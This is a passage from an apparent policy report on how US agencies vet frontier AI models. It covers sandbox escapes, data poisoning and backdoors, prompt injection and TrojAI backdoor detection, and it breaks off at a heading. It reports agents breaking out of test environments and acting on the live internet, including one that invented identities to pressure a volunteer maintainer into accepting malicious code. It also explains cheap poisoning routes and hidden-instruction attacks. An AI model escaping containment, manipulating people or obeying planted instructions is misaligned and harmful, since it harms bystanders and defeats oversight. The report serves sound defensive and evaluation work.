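An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign it hours before a planned ceremony in May because he did not want to risk the country's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Testers will probably have to rely on automated benchmarks, since a month leaves little time to investigate strange results or run a model through a long operation several times.

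The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. A company can therefore refuse to hand one over, but Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that it "can't decline the label" the NSA gives the model. The order attaches no penalty to the label. It also doesn't explain how the NSA would assess a model that its developer withholds, though the agency could presumably test it after release like any other customer.

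### How the programme has run

The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three days later it met with industry. The attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). But a week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that no participant had publicly described a final agreement.

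It is therefore unclear which companies have handed over models under the framework. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to all models, but Defense One noted that the statement did not establish that the programme was fully running.

The government was reviewing unreleased models before the framework existed. It worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out in July, and Google said that month that it had given the government early access to a cyber model. The government's dealings with Anthropic were less friendly. Forlini reported that in June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, effectively taking them off the market, and then worked with the company to tighten security before they returned. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary programme would probably keep this in mind.

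The export controls also caused parts of the NSA to lose access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The administration later lifted the restrictions. The agency was already using Mythos in its cyber work, so it had good reason to want a second model that it had already tested, in case the first became unavailable for reasons unrelated to its performance.

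The programme leaves out open-weight models. The White House told developers this at the August meeting, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. Once an open-weight model is released, the NSA can download it and study it without any special arrangement, which is one argument for the exclusion. But by then the developer can no longer recall the copies, so a test showing that the model is dangerously good at hacking is most useful before release. The order's definition of a covered model does not exclude open weights, so the NSA's director could presumably still apply the label to one.

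### CAISI's agreements and its missing reports

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had its own agreements with developers before the order. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department later removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

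The executive order gave CAISI no leading role. It instructs the three lead officials only to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. In his letter of 26 June, Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models help businesses avoid unsafe products.

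If the pause was only meant to last until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August. In November CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its GLM-5.2 assessment appears to be an exception, and it may have continued testing and sent the results to agencies privately.

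The centre also seems to be losing some of its independence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials there. CAISI is also small compared with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer.

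### Reports of a stricter regime

An Axios article published on 6 December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), describes a less voluntary system. It reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". This is one outlet's reporting, and the article does not name the models or explain what a rejection involved. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 may be among them, since the government held them back in June.

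If the account is right, the programme now comes close to preclearance, which the order does not authorise. Companies might comply anyway, because the government is a large customer and has already shown that it can use export controls.

The same article reported that AI companies told the NSA and CAISI they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had. However, a Reuters story of 7 December, published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One of the two said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's research came to a near standstill in November.

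The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for itself at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions because it has an unusually strong interest in encryption. But the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a newly discovered weakness could threaten its defensive work while helping its codebreaking.

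### Keep the test inside the test environment

A test of hacking ability can turn into a real attack if the model gets out of the practice network. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Nextgov/FCW, OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards to measure how well it could find and exploit software flaws, and the test was supposed to run in an isolated environment. Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its own models, and by September had disclosed a fourth. Its investigation found that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

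Britain's AI Security Institute had similar trouble. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs, or about 8%, with 19 separate cases in all. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer, who had no part in the experiment, was the last safeguard against the code and rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm.

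These incidents suggest that testers need to cut the model's internet connection even if they tell it that it is in a simulation. Before a run, testers should try to reach the internet from inside the environment, and they should use dummy passwords that open nothing real. They also need a record of every command and a way to stop the agent at once. These precautions matter more when the model's safeguards have been reduced, because it may be less likely to refuse or stop on its own.

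An agent often needs to download software or look things up, so testing it in isolation may underestimate what it can do. Testers can reduce this problem by putting copies of the necessary software inside the environment. An intelligence agency has a further reason to isolate the agent this way, because its test network may contain classified files or be close to systems that do. The secure testing environment that Congress ordered in December 2025 would suit this work if its designers plan for a model that tries to escape.

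### The argument over secret benchmarks

There are good reasons to keep the contents of a hacking benchmark secret. A detailed public test could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own tools, as Campus Technology noted. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the secrecy but acknowledges that publishing the test could also help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes the test fairer, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

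Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. By contrast, when the government approves a drug or a car, outsiders can usually read at least some of the criteria and review the records later. Developers whose staff lack security clearances may not learn why their model crossed the threshold, and smaller companies cannot judge whether the NSA treats everyone alike. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments will trust an American spy agency to certify AI for their use.

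Much of what the White House is withholding isn't classified. The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also secret, but the order does not classify the voluntary framework. When Axios asked about this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It is also unknown who the trusted partners are and whether they include any foreign governments, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, as described in its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration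 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The reasons for secrecy are convincing for the test questions and fairly convincing for the exact threshold. They are much weaker for the procedure, because an attacker would learn little from the rules on how long the government may keep a model or who qualifies as a trusted partner. A list of participants is harder to judge, because it could reveal which companies have powerful models in development.

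The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the benchmark without publishing it. The paper warns that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the government would still make the final decision. The outside review would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, but it would address the most serious objection while keeping the questions secret.

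### What a high cyber score leaves out

A high score on cyber tests shows that a model is powerful, but it is weak evidence that the model is suitable for intelligence analysts, because hacking and analysis require different kinds of success.

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a difficult network break-in, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^50), so capability testers should take the model very seriously. It could be dangerous even though it usually fails. High success rates can also mislead. If a drafting tool gets each citation right 95% of the time, again independently, the chance that all 20 citations in an assessment are right is only about 36% (0.95^20), which could make it a poor research assistant.

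Errors are also easier to spot in hacking, where software can check within seconds whether a break-in worked. Invented reports and doubtful judgements usually take longer to detect. A model could be excellent at finding software flaws and still accept an analyst's mistaken theory, and a hacking test would not reveal this.

Even cyber operators, who want a model that can hack, would need to know whether it attacks only permitted targets. A benchmark that counts only successful break-ins might have rewarded the resourcefulness of the agent that invented identities to get its code accepted.

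## Check the supply chain and the risk of poisoned data

An adversary may also cause a model to attack the wrong target, and can do so without breaking into the agency. A frontier model depends on text, data files and software from many outside sources, which make up its supply chain, and anyone can contribute to some of them.

### Where an adversary could interfere

The web pages that developers gather for pre-training are the easiest training data for an attacker to reach. In guidance on data security, the NSA and partner agencies (2025) describe two cheap ways to plant material in them. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing copies of the pages, so an attacker can buy a lapsed address and put new content there. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before it publishes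 copies of its articles, which it does twice a month at known times, leaving volunteers no time to undo the changes. The agencies cite an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is open to this attack.

An attacker may not need to own or edit a web page to poison training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can also plant text in public discussion areas on other people's websites. Because developers filter the data they collect, the researchers built a method for estimating how much planted text would survive. They concluded that the attack is feasible on the scale of the whole web.

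Fine-tuning data comes in much smaller sets, which an insider at the developer or the agency could alter. An attacker could also tamper with the stored weights. Some file formats let a model carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, according to supply-chain guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the NSA's Australian counterpart. The surrounding software has the same weaknesses as any other software. The directorate notes that in 2024, people who installed a compromised AI library also installed malware that mined cryptocurrency on their machines. Once the model is in use, an adversary can also write text for it to read, after the agency has finished its other checks.

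| Point of interference | What a buyer can check | What only the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Web data for training | Whether the developer will name its sources and vouch for them | The data itself, and how well the filters worked |
| Fine-tuning data | Every example the agency adds | The examples and scores from the developer's own post-training |
| Stored weights | Whether the file matches the one the developer released, and whether it contains code | Whether anyone altered the weights before release |
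| Software around the model | Anything that runs on the agency's machines | The software behind a service that the company hosts |
| Text the model reads in use | Who can add documents, and how the model reacts to hidden instructions | How the developer trained the model to resist such instructions |

### What the NSA advises

The NSA's AI Security Center has written or endorsed several guides to these risks. They are advice for organisations that run AI systems, including the owners of national security systems. They don't describe how the NSA vets the models it uses, but an agency could use them as a checklist.

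*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an early guide from April 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. The May 2025 data security guide builds on it (see the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025) and covers how to protect a model's data in much more detail.

The first recommendation in the 2025 guide from the NSA and partner agencies is that organisations record where their data came from and every later change to it, in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. If an analyst found a forged report in a model's document store, the log should show who put it there and what else came from the same source.

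The agencies also recommend hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, and a signature shows who vouched for that version. With both, an agency can detect that someone swapped the weights on their way from the developer, but not anything that went wrong earlier. As the Australian Signals Directorate points out, a hash verifies a file only against its source, so a model that learned a backdoor in training would pass.

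Access control limits who can change the data and what the model can reach. Monitoring means watching inputs and outputs for anything odd. The 2025 guide's rule of thumb is that a slow decline in performance probably means the training data is out of date, while a sudden change suggests an attack. This seems sound for crude attacks, but it won't catch a backdoor that hasn't been triggered yet.

For a model that someone else trained, the guide relies on the supplier's word. It says buyers should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate that the model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this promise, because a developer that has hardly looked can sign it honestly. The agencies call filtering training data at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods.

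The supply-chain guide of October 2025, which the Australian directorate updated in March 2026 and the NSA co-signed, is more useful to a buyer because it includes questions for vendors, such as how they make sure nobody has tampered with their training data. The guide also recommends an AI bill of materials, a document that lists a model's components, training data sources and known limitations. Buyers should keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved, and write audit rights into their contracts.

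The newest guide is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents. Several would limit the damage from a poisoned model as well as a reckless one. These include giving agents only the access they need, restricting them to approved network addresses, and building a way to stop them quickly. The agencies advise designing these controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weak spots.

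The 2025 data guide covers false information in training data, whether an attacker planted it or it got there by accident. Removing it should prevent some errors. But a model trained only on true statements can still invent a source, so an agency could complete the whole checklist without finding out how often its model makes things up.

### How little poison a model needs

The size of training datasets once seemed to offer some protection, because researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science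 and AI.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger phrase and then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

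For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models. They then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the continuations. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

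The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The extra clean text in the larger training sets gave no visible protection.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, so the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest training set, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

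The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which matters to an agency that plans to fine-tune a model itself. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and the researchers warn that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors.

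These results cast doubt on a suggestion in the NSA's guide, published five months earlier, to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are only a few. By most standards, 250 documents would count as a few. Clean data may help more if it comes after the poisoned data. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

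The study has important limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and to notice, and frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The team also didn't put its poisoned models through realistic post-training, which might have removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

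Anthropic gives two more reasons to worry less about poisoning. It argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training set, since someone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. It also notes that defenders move second, so they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan. But this advantage belongs mainly to the developer, which holds the data.

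### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They gave the backdoor a harmful purpose and put the models through a full course of clean post-training. The models had up to 4 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens before learning to operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change the script at any time.

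One trigger was a file path containing an AI company's name, which a user might type during normal work. When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on about 93% of the test prompts, compared with 52% for the middle-sized model and 13% for the smallest. The larger models were therefore easier to corrupt, at least within this modest range of sizes. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger, so a tester who measured only capability would have had no reason to suspect them.

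However, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about half a million documents of the kind these researchers used. They also tried just 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. In a single training run, the command then appeared on 1.4% of prompts, which might be enough for an attacker with access to many machines. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. Teaching a model harmful actions therefore seems to take much more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish, although the two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

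The file-path trigger should especially worry intelligence agencies. An adversary who learned how an agency names its folders could choose a trigger that occurs only on that agency's network. The developer and other customers would be unlikely to come across it in testing. Hu and colleagues think the practical defence is to check an agent's commands before they run, for example by having a person approve risky ones. Searching the finished model for the backdoor is a separate task.

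### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still write something that the model will read later. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document for the model to follow. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the retrieved material as text, and can't reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only supposed to read. For example, a captured email might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to omit all mention of a certain ship.

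An agent that obeys such a line can do more harm than a tool that only writes summaries. CAISI calls this problem agent hijacking and warns that an attacker could make an agent send out its user's sensitive data or download and run malicious code. A classified network with no route to the internet would make it harder to get data out. But a hijacked agent might still delete files or move them to where more people can read them, and it could put hidden instructions for the next agent in its report.

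Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to poisoned data because part of their job is to read what their adversaries write. A foreign service that suspects someone is intercepting its messages could add hidden instructions for an AI model to them with almost no effort.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) measured how often such attacks succeed. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. All the models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from about one attempt in 200 to one in 12, and some methods worked on several model families. Even at the lowest rate, an adversary who planted 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The contestants were trying hard and the models are now about a year old or older, so an agency shouldn't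 assume these rates apply to the model it is buying.

The competition has since become a regular event, with the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI among the partners, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. An agency could run a private version by hiding harmless instructions in copies of its own documents, such as an order to add a particular word to the summary, and counting how often the model follows them. The agency can do this better than the developer because it knows what its files look like and which tools its AI agents will have.

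Planted documents can also mislead a model without containing any instructions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites an experiment in which five malicious documents for each targeted question misled a retrieval system more than 90% of the time. Recognising a deceptive source is partly a matter of sound analysis by the model, but controlling who can add documents to the store is a security job.

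The October 2026 incident guidance may leave a gap here. If a hidden instruction or a deliberate backdoor caused an agent's action, NIST, NSA and CISA count the agent as having followed an adversary's orders, and they don't treat the hijacking as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but in the first hour an agency may not know why its agent has started copying files. To find out, it will need a record of everything the agent read and did.

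### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models are the hardest case for supply-chain checks. Some are very capable, and anyone can download them. An agency might want one to study a rival's technology, or might unknowingly receive one in a product a contractor built on it.

If the agency runs the model on its own isolated machines, the Chinese developer can't see the questions, cut off access or quietly replace the model with a new version. The agency can also inspect the weights.

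But the model keeps whatever it learned in training, including any backdoor. A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing the training data, so the agency may know even less about the data than it would with an American supplier that had agreed to answer questions. A certificate from the developer would also be less reliable. Chinese agents could plant poisoned pages for an American developer to collect, but that developer would want to find them. A Chinese developer might be under pressure from its government to leave a backdoor in and sign the certificate anyway. None of this shows that any particular Chinese model has a backdoor.

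CAISI's tests do show other traits that remain when a model is moved to a new machine. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored when it answered in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An agency that tested it only in English could miss the censorship and give the model to analysts who read Chinese sources. This is an unusual case where concerns about a model's origin and its analysis overlap.

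Security results vary by model. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, appeared potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but its safeguards still allowed it to help develop cyber attacks. An agency can't assume that all Chinese models have the same weaknesses, and resistance to hijacking doesn't indicate whether a model has a backdoor.

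According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026. CNAS says CAISI found significant security flaws in the models and "deep ideological alignment" with the Chinese Communist Party. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, also promotes American AI. When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary used them to declare that American AI dominates. That is a good reason for an agency to repeat the measurements that matter to it, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

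### Get the supplier's answers in writing

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, proposes a way to get better information from suppliers. It addresses a problem that the UK and the US share. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) argues that British agencies need private companies to keep up with the latest AI, because the government lacks the skills and the money, but that outsourcing reduces the agencies' direct oversight of how systems are developed.

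CETaS's framework includes a system card, a standard form of about eight pages for describing an AI system. The framework is meant to help suppliers and national security customers share information about a system's risks before anyone deploys it, according to a UK government case study, the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*. A standard form makes suppliers easier to compare, and missing information is easier to notice on it than in a sales presentation.

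An American agency could build a similar card from the guidance that the NSA has already signed. For a frontier model, it might ask the supplier to provide:

- the main sources of the training data, including any other model that the supplier started from or copied answers from;
- the methods it used to filter out planted material, with test results showing how much they caught;
- the names of outside contractors who wrote or scored fine-tuning examples;
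- the hash and signature of the exact version it is delivering;
- a list of the software that the model needs in order to run;
- the results of its prompt-injection tests, and the tools the model had at the time.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls this general approach "Know Your Supplier" and urges policymakers to look beyond training data to all the data in the supply chain. For an agency, that would include its own document stores and records of what users ask.

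A supplier can fill in a card carelessly or dishonestly, so somebody has to check the answers. Agencies may struggle to find outsiders to do it. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that a range of factors limit both supply and demand for AI assurance services in Britain. An agency with few checkers of its own should probably start with the filter tests, because a supplier that has never measured how much poison its filters catch has little basis for certifying that its data is clean.

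## Scan the model for hidden backdoors

An agency that has a model's weights can look for a backdoor itself instead of relying on the supplier's assurances. In 2020, IARPA started a research programme, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), to find out how well this works. The programme, which calls backdoors "Trojans", published its final report in January 2026.

TrojAI concentrated on finished models because a buyer often gets nothing else. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), points out that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can't see the training data. IARPA's web page for the programme, *TrojAI*, adds that a trojan might survive when someone adapts a published model for a new job. Its example is a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues.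 An adversary could train the model to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

### How IARPA tested the detectors

To score a detector, testers need to know which models contain trojans. NIST and its partner laboratories trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half with trojans. They ranged in size from simple malware filters to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

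The testers planted trojans in image models by adding a trigger to some training pictures and changing those pictures' labels. For example, *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes giving a model a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The model learns to read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any that have a yellow square. Later triggers were subtler. Some worked only on one type of sign or in one part of the picture, and others tinted the whole image like an Instagram filter. In models that locate objects, a trigger could make the marked object disappear from the results.

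The programme covered several other kinds of AI. In text models, the trigger was a word or phrase. Game-playing agents learned to cross a grid safely but walk into lava when the trigger appeared. Malware detectors learned to label malicious files as safe if they had certain features.

The work went in rounds, each on one kind of model. The testers published a training set of models, labelled to show which had backdoors, and kept a test set hidden. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on machines with no network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. This kept the teams from inspecting the hidden models by hand. But they could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually have tuned a detector to the test set, so most rounds had a second hidden set to check for this. In an image round that the testers examined closely,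 detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but not much better on the test set than on the second hidden set. The detectors were therefore partly overfitted to the published models, but repeated submissions hadn't tuned them to the test set.

The testers published fewer models over time, from 1,000 in the first image round to 12 in the first language-model round. A real buyer would have few or no examples to learn from.

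### What the scores measure

A detector outputs the probability that a model has a trojan. At first the programme scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when a detector is confident and wrong. For a clean model, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), where p is the detector's output. An output of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 2.3 and an output of 0.999 gets about 6.9, although both would raise the same false alarm. Teams responded by capping the probabilities their detectors gave. In one malware round, a team gave only 0 or 0.92 for every model and got the lowest penalty, even though another submission separated clean models from trojaned ones better.

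IARPA later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.0. An agency also has to choose a cut-off above which it will treat a model as suspect, and it can't tell from AUC alone how many false alarms to expect at that cut-off.

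### Weight analysis

Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for traces of a trojan, usually without running the model. Researchers start with a set of models known to be clean or trojaned. For each layer of each model, they compute summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight. They also treat the layer as a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. They then train a simple classifier on these figures to tell the clean models from the trojaned ones. To scan a new model, they compute the same figures and use the classifier to estimate the probability of a trojan.

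Two models that behave identically may have weights that look very different, because the units within a layer can be in any order without changing what the model does. One team dealt with this complication by sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them. On small models that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87.

Weight analysis is fast. One detector scanned all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. Weight analysis works especially well when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known original, because the analyst can subtract the original's weights and study only what changed. An agency could do this with a contractor's product built on a public open-weight model. With a new frontier model, the agency has no clean original to subtract, and training a collection of clean and trojaned frontier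 models for comparison would be very expensive.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a hidden behaviour to an input that sets it off. On an image model, the scanner picks a label that an attacker might want, such as "speed limit sign", and takes some clean pictures of other things. It adds a patch of random colours to each picture and calculates how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the model's confidence in the chosen label. It then repeatedly adjusts the patch to raise that confidence, with a penalty for large patches, until it has the smallest patch it can find that makes the model give that label. A patch that covers most of the picture will work on almost any model, but if a very small patch works for one label, somebody may have planted a backdoor.

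Searching every label this way takes a lot of computing. When TrojAI moved on to models that locate objects, existing scanners averaged about 50 hours per model, but the programme allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising labels and parts of the image.

Text is harder to search than images because a scanner can't change a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases, far too many to try. The same team instead treated the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, so the scanner could adjust the weights a little at a time until a few likely words stood out.

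For large language models, the team searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Its method, BAIT, works because a model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence will usually finish that sentence once given the first word, even without the trigger. The scanner adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to some ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words almost regardless of the prompt. In the team's tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods.

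Inversion can also give an agency evidence it can check. If a scanner proposes a trigger, a tester can type it in and see how the model responds, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. Some TrojAI researchers suggest using weight analysis as a first screen, since it takes little compute, and inversion to confirm what it finds.

### How well the detectors did

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in some rounds. They count a few related techniques as trigger inversion. Small differences between the columns mean little.

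| Round | What the models did | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | None listed | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged whether a text was positive or negative | None listed | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Located objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Located objects, with more varied models and data | 0.75 | 0.93 |
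| July 2023 | Crossed a grid with lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answered questions from a text | 0.97 | None listed |
| November 2023 | Detected malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detected malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Wrote text (large language models) | None listed | 1.00 |

Weight analysis performance dropped the most when the models became more varied. In August 2022, the object-locating models came in two designs and used one dataset, so the classifier could learn what a trojan looked like in each design. Six months later, the designs and datasets were more mixed, and the classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.75. Trigger inversion performance hardly dropped, because the method tests what a model does and depends less on whether the model resembles earlier ones.

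One team's weight-analysis detector also did worse on larger models when the team held the data and type of trigger constant. A small model has little spare capacity, so a trojan has to change some weights noticeably, whereas in a large model many tiny changes can produce the same behaviour and look like ordinary variation.

The perfect score on large language models came from an easy test. The round had only 12 hidden models, and in every trojan a fixed phrase triggered a fixed response more than 95% of the time. The testers found that the models had learned the phrases too well. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it saw "mercury".

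In October 2024 the testers made the task harder with new models, some of which would answer a question correctly and then advertise a made-up product in different words each time. BAIT looks for a fixed response, so it would probably perform poorly on these. The report's main list of trigger-inversion scores has none for that round.

### Faults that nobody planted

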